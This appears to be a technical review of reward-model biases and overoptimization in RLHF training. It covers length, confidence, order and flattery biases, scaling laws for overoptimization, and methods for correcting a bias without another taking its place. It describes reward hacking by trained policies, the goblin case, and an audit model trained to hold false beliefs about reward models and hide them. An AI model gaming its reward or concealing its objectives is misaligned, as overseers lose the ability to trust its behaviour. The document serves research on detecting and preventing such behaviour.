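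Reward models can also be biased by answer order. When a question lists several possible answers, the score for the correct one may depend on its position in the list. In a multiple-choice format, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 15 to 28 points for DeBERTa and 1 to 17 points for the newer models. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, the main Skywork model's accuracy on school mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, but it didn't differ at all on another dataset.

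DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. A policy trained with one of the newer models could learn to recommend whichever option the user listed first. If the woman asked whether she should write, phone or visit, the policy could lean towards recommending writing. Fein and colleagues did not test this, and the effect might be much weaker on a question without a correct answer.

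### Which score would each bias raise?

The reward models in these tests return one overall score, so the tests can't show which bias would affect helpfulness, correctness or coherence in a model that scores them separately. The last column of the table is therefore an inference.

| Feature | What these experiments found in trained policies | Score it would probably raise |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Exploited with reward models from 2023 | Helpfulness |
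| Flattery and agreement | Some forms increased and others didn't | Helpfulness |
| Expressed confidence | No training test | Correctness |
| Formatting | Exploited in one of two runs with a planted bonus | Coherence |
| Model style | No training test | Unclear |
| Answer order | No training test | Correctness |

A confident tone seems especially likely to affect correctness scores, because a reward model that can't check a claim may treat the tone as evidence. The weak results for correctness in Huo and colleagues' probes fit this explanation.

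The case for length is weaker because a regression model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings may have little length bias to exploit, although a longer response can look more complete and so more helpful. Any such bias could also affect the model's correctness score, which depends partly on completeness. Better formatting couldn't raise a typical response's coherence score much, since most responses already score near the maximum.

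Averaging three scores reduces a bias that affects only one of them. If a confident tone adds 0.6 only to correctness, the average rises by 0.2. If the halo effect makes that tone raise all three scores by 0.6, the average also rises by 0.6. Even a 0.2 increase could matter late in training, when the responses in a group score almost the same and GRPO magnifies the remaining differences.

### OpenAI's goblins

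Laboratory tests start with a list of suspected biases, but a company training a chatbot may not know which biases to look for, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in some of its responses asked colleagues to include them in the investigation of these complaints. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

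This time, OpenAI found that most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. It told the model to be playful and enthusiastic and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, so the team also examined the rewards. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses with "goblin" or "gremlin". No one had intended to reward these words, which were presumably just one way of sounding playful.

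The habit then spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy instructions. A policy uses the same network whatever its instructions, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Training on the model's own responses probably made the goblin habit worse. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful responses earn rewards, some of them mention goblins, and developers then use the model's responses for further fine-tuning. The team found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

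OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention them.

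This case is unusually complete because OpenAI checked both the reward and the policy's behaviour, but it is not a controlled experiment. The company didn't say how large the score differences were, what kind of model produced the Nerdy reward, or what happened when it trained the same policy without that reward. The loop is a plausible explanation for the increase in GPT-5.5, but the presence of creature words in its fine-tuning data doesn't show how much of the increase those words caused.

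Goblins were also easy to notice. If the reward had favoured a slightly more confident tone, users might not have noticed anything odd, and counting specific words would not have revealed the bias.

### A model trained to believe in biases

In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked researchers to discover it. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour. For example, it learned that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and that they penalize a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs.

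*Diff Mining* tests a way to uncover this kind of training by comparing the probabilities a model gives to words before and after fine-tuning. The words that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "AI", and "AI" pointed to the theme the beliefs had in common.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins had earned higher rewards, whereas Anthropic deliberately gave the audited model false beliefs about chocolate and Kotlin. The audit is therefore more useful for testing detection methods than for estimating how often ordinary training produces a policy that exploits its reward model. It also suggests checking for ideas about reward models that a policy could in principle pick up from its training text, as well as those it learns from the rewards.

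## How much optimization can a reward model withstand?

Training against a biased reward model can improve a policy's real quality a good deal before the biases do much harm, but researchers disagree about how long the improvement lasts. Some think a learned score is safe only if developers keep training short or keep the policy close to its starting model. Lambert warns that reinforcement learning tends to find every available increase in reward. He adds that too much training can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable reward hacking.

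Others think the limit depends on the reward model, and that with a good enough one, developers will finish training before they reach the limit. This view would help justify recipes without a KL penalty, such as AM-Thinking-v1's.

The disagreement is about where true quality peaks, and finding the peak takes many human comparisons. Suppose people prefer a policy's responses to the starting model's 60% of the time at one point in training and 58% of the time a little later. Researchers would need about 9,500 human comparisons at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

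### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as true quality. The experiment at OpenAI had four steps:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair counted as the preferred one.
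2. The team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.
4. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model, which the policy had never trained on.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. One of their prompts was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With N at 10, the proxy picked "A sponge". With N at 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 to the sponge's 0.23. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. (Single prompts are erratic. With N at 30,000, the proxy picked a response about potholes that the gold model liked slightly better than the sponge.)

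Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises early on, and β sets how much the proxy's errors then lower it. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

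The formulas came from trying different shapes, so their fit alone would be weak evidence. But the best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very early in training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

### Finding the peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of the formula is zero. For best-of-N, that means α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1.2 for α and 0.3 for β, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4, and the gold score there is 2 × (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.2. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of about 147 responses reaches this peak.

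For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, corresponding to a KL divergence of 20.

The formulas also give the cost of stopping in the wrong place. These percentages are the same for any positive α and β:

| KL divergence when optimization stops | Share of peak gain, best-of-N | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
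|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| The peak's | 100% | 100% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

Stopping much too early does less harm than stopping much too late, so developers who don't know where the peak is have a reason to stop early.

The same formula also supports the more optimistic view. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was about the same for proxy reward models of every size, but β was lower for larger ones. If β in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 20 to 106, and the gold score at the peak rises from 1.79 to 3.09. A moderately better reward model could therefore withstand far more optimization. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

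The main weakness of the experiment is that it measures true quality with a gold model instead of human judgment. If the gold model overrated flattery, the experiment would count flattery as true quality and treat the proxies' rewards for it as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. With real annotators, quality could peak earlier than it does in these curves.

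### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to a method that trains directly on preference pairs. It replaced the gold score with GPT-4 win rates, and d with how far the policy separates preferred responses from rejected ones. The formula still fitted well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality has at most one turning point as N increases in best-of-N sampling, which helps explain why such a simple curve works.

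*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-N experiment with newer and larger models to find out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had seen that more data helped, but hadn't found a clean formula for the effect. The gold model had 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the team took the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192.

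This peak grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The fitted curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, only slightly more than the 99.0% explained by a curve in plain ln M. The difference was statistically clear only for the larger proxies. The team increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the gain may come from a wider range of prompts and not from the number of comparisons.

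Their theory explains why data should set a limit. It treats the true quality of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain of any policy that learns from the comparisons is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, more optimization can help. When the data term is smaller, it can't, because M comparisons tell the policy about at most 2M responses. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow with log(pM), so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

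This limit explains why gains stop, but not why quality then falls. In the theory, an ideal reward model scores each response at its expected quality given the data, so a response the data gives no information about gets an average score. Optimizing such a score can't lower expected quality. But real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores, as the proxy did with the tornado. More training data should help, and so would a reward model that better detects responses its training data doesn't cover.

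Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Training runs with current reward models have had varied results. In Scale AI's rubric experiments, only the policy trained with the weaker judge had a HealthBench score that peaked and then fell before training ended. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for 600 GRPO steps with the main Skywork reward model and a KL penalty. The policy's factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed about the same. This is mildly encouraging for the optimistic view, but it doesn't show that a longer run or a weaker penalty would have been safe.

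### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. When Gao and colleagues added one, it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

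A deeper problem is that KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed, and a small change can be enough to exploit an extreme error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this makes the penalty useless if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) A quantity X is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

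$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Suppose one in a million of the starting model's responses contains some odd phrase that the reward model overrates by 100 points, and one in a trillion contains a phrase that it overrates by 10,000. The table shows what happens if the policy uses one of these phrases slightly more often and otherwise stays the same:

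| Error in the reward | Share of responses, before → after | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 in a million → 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 points | 1 in a trillion → 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 |

The more extreme error gives ten times the gain for a quarter of the KL divergence. With β at 0.04, the penalty would be less than a thousandth of a point. Yet 99.9% of the responses are no better than before, and the rest contain a meaningless phrase. If errors keep growing this quickly as they become rarer, the average reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

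With light-tailed errors, the required KL divergence grows along with the gain in score. If the probability of an error of x points were e^(−x), the same two changes would require KL divergences of 0.94 and 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that overoptimization would never happen under certain conditions. If the errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

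The independence condition is hard to meet. A reward model might judge very good and very bad responses perfectly but make large random errors on middling ones. Even if those errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest rewards go almost entirely to middling responses whose scores were raised by error, because excellent responses are rarer and their scores aren't inflated. Kwa and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that unbiased, light-tailed errors are not enough without independence.

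### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also tested Starling on 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

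Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence it found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. A policy could gain far more reward at the same KL divergence by writing more of the responses that Starling already scored well.

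This is good news, but it comes from two models that are now old and is weak evidence about newer reward models or judge models. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Even if an extreme error exists, training might not find it, since a response with a probability of one in a trillion would almost never appear unless smaller errors led the policy towards it step by step.

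Light tails also don't explain away Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues think the gold scores most likely fell because errors and quality were not independent, so that whatever earned undeserved reward also made responses worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Ensembles and bounded rewards

Developers can also try to make the reward itself harder to exploit, for example by using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models. This reduced overoptimization in PPO experiments by Coste's team, but *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial, and a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

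An ensemble can remove only the errors its members don't share. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Taking the lowest of three models' scores removes the bonus for a needless apology if only one model gives it, but not if all three learned this bias from the same preference data.

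Another option is to bound the reward, for example by passing it through a curve that levels off at 0 and 1. This prevents the heavy-tailed failure, because a response used one time in 1,000 could add at most 0.001 to the average reward, however large the original error was. The bound has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding only the policy's average reward could make things worse, because once the average is near its ceiling, shrinking the KL divergence increases the policy's objective more than improving its other responses does.

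The log-sigmoid transformation, which levels off for high scores but has no lower bound, did better than raw rewards in the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness. But a bound doesn't correct modest, systematic errors. The bonus that Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately built into their judge was never more than 0.5, and it still did a lot of damage. A bound can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward were the same as for an ordinary bad day. Bounding loses less information when ratings run from 0 to 4, since the annotators' scale is already bounded.

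Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal parts, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that each new reward model is as good for its part of the run as the first was, which may be too optimistic. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and reward models that adapt to each other often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

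### DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only briefly when training its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 included general prompts and preference-based rewards. The team found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking, and the paper's supplement documents this. For reasoning problems, they used only rules to check the answers, because they had seen learned reward models get hacked in large-scale training. They had trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, with such rules for 10,400 steps.

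DeepSeek had taken some care over its reward model for helpfulness. The company's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of responses four times in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure that chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. They still limited training against the reward model to 400 steps, which favours the cautious view. But the reward model learned from only 66,000 pairs, compared with 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2, so a better one might have withstood more optimization.

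The short run seems to have been enough for a large benefit. The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores from before and after the final stage. Scores rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, while accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8.

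These figures cover all 1,700 steps, so they don't show how much the last 400 contributed. Also, DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model may have learned some of that benchmark's preferences.

DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty. In the first stage, β was 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The last stage kept most of these settings. A penalty like this slows the policy's changes but doesn't keep it close to where it started, so the limit on steps probably did more to prevent overoptimization.

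Training recipes without a KL penalty restrain the policy in other ways. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they don't know why. A low learning rate and a short run also help. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained on chat prompts improved greatly with the KL coefficient β set to zero. Such results show that developers can do without the penalty, but not that the reward model could have withstood a much longer run.

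### What evidence would decide the question

The most useful experiment would repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with people in place of the gold model. Researchers would train policies against several reward models of different quality, well past the point where developers normally stop, and have people judge versions of each policy saved during training. If quality with the best reward models peaked only after the usual stopping point, or levelled off without falling, the optimistic view would be right in practice. If it peaked early even with those models, short runs would be necessary.

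The researchers should train some runs with a KL penalty and others without, and compare them at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of steps. If the penalty only slows training, both kinds of run will have the same quality at the same divergence. The judges should also check accuracy separately from overall preference, because a policy's responses could keep getting more pleasant to read for thousands of steps after they started to contain more mistakes.

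Cost is the main obstacle. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports using a gold reward model because its researchers couldn't afford a human study. A cheaper start would be to repeat Kwa and colleagues' tail tests on current reward models, using responses from policies already trained against them. Large scoring errors are most likely on those responses, and Kwa and colleagues tested only random tokens, the output of an ordinary chat model and the results of their search.

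## Can a bias be removed without another taking its place?

Developers can try to correct the reward model instead of stopping training early. If it overrates long responses, for example, they can subtract points for length and train the policy on the corrected scores. Optimists expect reward models to improve this way, one bias at a time. Critics point out that training still pushes the policy towards the highest available score, so a policy that can no longer raise its score by padding may start to raise it by sounding certain. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution".

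### Removing a direction from the reward model

As in the HelpSteer models, the score is a weighted sum, w · h, of the numbers that represent the response inside the network. Fein and colleagues looked for a pattern in h that goes with length. They ran the reward model on pairs of correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, one short and one padded. Subtracting the average h of the short solutions from the average h of the padded ones gave a direction, p, which they rescaled to have length 1. To correct the score of a new response, they removed the part of its h that lies along p:

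$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

When α is 1, the correction removes that part completely. The score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p), so it stays the same if the reward model wasn't using that direction.

Suppose h has only two numbers, one for quality and one for wordiness, with weights of 2 and 0.5. A padded response with quality 1 and wordiness 4 scores 4, and a better, shorter one with quality 1.5 and wordiness 1 scores 3.5. Once the correction removes wordiness, the padded response scores 2 and the shorter one scores 3.

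The method needs little labelled data and no retraining. The team tried it on the five reward models in which they had measured biases:

| Bias | Result |
|---|---|
| Length | The accuracy gap between short and long correct solutions shrank |
| Hedging | Reward models penalized hedges less, and preferred them on questions they got wrong |
| Answer order | Scores depended less on position in three of the five models |
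| Agreement with the user | Wrong agreement could not be reduced without reducing right agreement or causing other problems |
| Model style | Too entangled with content for a simple correction, in the team's view |

On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the length correction cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for the main Skywork model. The Skywork model had penalized long correct solutions in mathematics, so the correction slightly raised its scores for long responses.

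A bias toward agreement is harder to remove because agreeing with the user is often a sign of a good response. If a parent suggests the right dose of a medicine, a good response confirms it. A reward model that stopped using agreement would be worse at recognizing correct answers.

Even for the biases that yielded, the strength of the correction mattered. When the team removed the directions for its low, medium and high confidence labels, the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and its accuracy depended on α:

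| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B (the main model) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Allen Institute | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Removing the bias at full strength doubled the correlation for one model but cut it by almost two thirds for another, presumably because it also removed real information about confidence. Developers therefore need a good test to choose the strength, which may have to differ for each reward model.

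The corrections did little harm to general accuracy. Correcting for length, hedging and position together lowered the five models' average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team's statistical test ruled out only a loss of 5 points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the leaderboard.

Fein and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-corrected win rate rose for four of the five reward models. In school mathematics, the accuracy of the chosen responses rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. These gains are modest, but selecting responses with a reward model is closer to training than scoring a fixed benchmark is. For AlpacaEval, the team built a new length direction from 293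 other prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so developers may need a new direction for each kind of request.

Nobody seems to have tried removing a direction from h in a model with separate scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Because those scores share the same h, removing a direction could change all of them. Removing the length direction would also damage a verbosity score. Developers could avoid these effects by using the corrected h for some scores and the original for others.

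### Separating quality from everything else

Removing a direction works only for biases that someone has already named. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this limitation in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits h into two smaller representations during training. One, z^c, is meant to hold what makes a response good, and the other, z^nc, everything else, such as length and style. The score depends only on z^c.

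Several parts of the training objective encourage this split:

- The usual preference loss trains z^c to predict which response people chose.
- A penalty on the amount of information in z^c discourages it from keeping details it doesn't need.
- A second network tries to predict people's choices from z^nc, while the rest of the model learns to make that prediction fail.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two representations together to retain the information in h, so the model can't simply throw most of it away.

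The third part uses gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the second network's training signal before it reaches the rest of the model. The rest of the model therefore learns to remove whatever information would help the second network make its prediction.

In theory, this doesn't guarantee that z^c is free of bias. If annotators tend to choose longer responses, length helps to predict their choices. The preference loss then encourages the model to keep length in z^c, while the gradient reversal encourages it to remove length from z^nc. Only the information penalty discourages keeping length in z^c.

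The experiments went better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in their training data. At test time, they added it to 30% of both. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy on dialogue by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. They call this a test of sycophancy, but a stock opening phrase is much simpler than agreeing with a user's mistake, so the result doesn't show that CausalRM can remove the kind of agreement that resisted linear correction.

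CausalRM's scores also barely changed with the length of mathematics solutions, whereas the other reward models tended to score longer solutions lower. On ordinary dialogue preference data, its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model.

The team then used PPO to train one policy with CausalRM and another with the standard reward model. On dialogue prompts similar to the training data, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the other policy, tied 33.1% and lost 12.1%. On less familiar prompts, it won 51.3% and lost 16.1%. The judge, Qwen3-Max, is also a language model, so it may share biases with the reward model. The mathematics results don't have this problem, because a program could check the answers. On five unfamiliar datasets, the CausalRM policy got 89.6% right, compared with 83.1% for the other policy.

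These results are good evidence that a better-designed reward model can produce a better policy. They are weaker evidence about whether another bias replaces the one removed, because the main tests of bias covered only length and one planted phrase, and both were run on the reward model instead of the policy's responses.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the direction-removal method, looked for substitution in a training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the main Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

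$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

The experiments used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. With λ at 8, a response that is 50 tokens longer than another loses an extra 4 points.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
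| Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended. But the policy also became more confident, its confidence predicted correctness less well, and it answered far fewer trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a team that checked only MMLU and length would have considered the correction a success. Confidence and accuracy had stayed steady in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes.

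A length penalty could raise the policy's confidence because hedging takes words. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is roughly ten tokens long, so with λ at 8 it lowers the reward by about 0.8 points. Skywork's reward model already tends to score hedged answers lower, so dropping the phrase both reduces the penalty and tends to raise the model's score. The lower scores for hedging weren't enough to change the policy's confidence in the runs without a length penalty, but they may have been enough when combined with the penalty.

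The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because extra confidence doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. Perhaps the policy stopped writing out facts that would have led it to the right answer, which would matter less on a multiple-choice test. If so, part of the damage came from removing useful length rather than from a new bias. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it covers only one small policy and one reward model.

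This reward model may not have needed a length penalty, since it penalized long correct solutions in mathematics. A reward model with a large length bias might have benefited more from the same correction.

The team also tested for sycophancy by measuring how often the policy changed its answers under pressure from a user, and found no significant change. But length and flattery can be linked in other settings. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. If the same pattern held for the woman writing to her brother, a length penalty could favour telling her that she had done nothing wrong.

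### Why a fixed test can't settle it

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of prompts and responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developers know the true quality of every response in it.

This example adapts their proof. Suppose responses differ in length, confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy matters. The reward model gives equal credit for all three, and the correction removes the credit for length. The correction works perfectly on the fixed test because the corrected reward no longer depends on length.

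The effect of removing a bias during training depends on the starting policy's responses. If its accurate responses tend to be long, rewarding length also raises accuracy, and removing that reward lowers it again. In a simple model where the features are normally distributed and the KL coefficient β is 1, removing the reward for length lowers average length by one standard deviation. The average of every other feature changes by the negative of its correlation with length, also measured in standard deviations.

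| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each row describes a different starting policy. The reward model, the correction and the fixed test are the same in every row, so the benchmark score is too. The benchmark contains no information about which policy the developers will train, and in this example the policy determines the outcome.

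Developers can tell the four cases apart by training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then comparing the accuracy and confidence of their responses. The team proves that this is enough, assuming developers can measure true quality and know which other features to watch. Both are hard for open-ended requests.

The impossibility result also has an exception when the test responses come from the policy that developers are about to train. Developers can then estimate the outcome of training by weighting each response by exp(r/β), the same formula that describes the ideal policy, so that responses with high rewards count more. But this estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the policy towards responses it rarely produced before, which is when developers most need a warning.

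A correction can also change the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change any ranking, so a benchmark that checks rankings gives the same result. But under the KL-penalized objective, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, which lets the policy move further from its starting model.

The theorem applies to any reward that is a single number, including an average of three scores or a grade from a rubric. It shows that a fixed test can miss a new bias that replaces the old one, but not how often real corrections cause this.

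### Published corrections under a second test

To see whether this happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections on five reward models. One, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many prompts, then subtracts it from the scores.

This correction did very well by its own measure. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length over all prompts together fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics, all five reward models ended up favouring longer responses. When the reward models picked the best of several responses, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy in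 mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one.

Bradley–Terry offsets help explain how removing one bias can create another. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 5 to two essays written for the same prompt, one 400 words long and the other 500. It gives a score of 1 to two factual answers to another prompt, one 20 words long and the other 120. The model shows no length preference within either prompt, but across all four responses, longer ones score higher. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by about one point per 100 words. Subtracting that line would make the 500-word essay score about a point lower than the 400-word one, creating a bias toward shorter responses within each prompt. GRPO and best-of-N compare responses only within a prompt, so the new bias would affect them.

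The direction-removal method held up better, improving results for four of the five reward models, though it made them worse for the fifth.

The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five, including the two that the team retested, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured trained or selected responses and reported improvements, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in quality on such responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which a length correction is quite likely to change.

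This is a demanding standard, and a correction can succeed without meeting it. Some of the 12 with reported improvements may well have removed a bias without introducing another. But the survey shows that optimists can't yet cite a published case that rules out substitution.

The team's own test also has limits. It compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others. It treats each feature as either useful or spurious, although length is often partly useful. It covers only measured features, so a clean result rules out substitution among those features but not a change in others.

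### What benchmark scores predict

A fixed test may still help developers choose a reward model, even if it can't certify a correction. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in use and found that the scores correlated strongly with best-of-N performance. This makes sense because in both the benchmark and best-of-N, the reward model picks the best of several finished responses.

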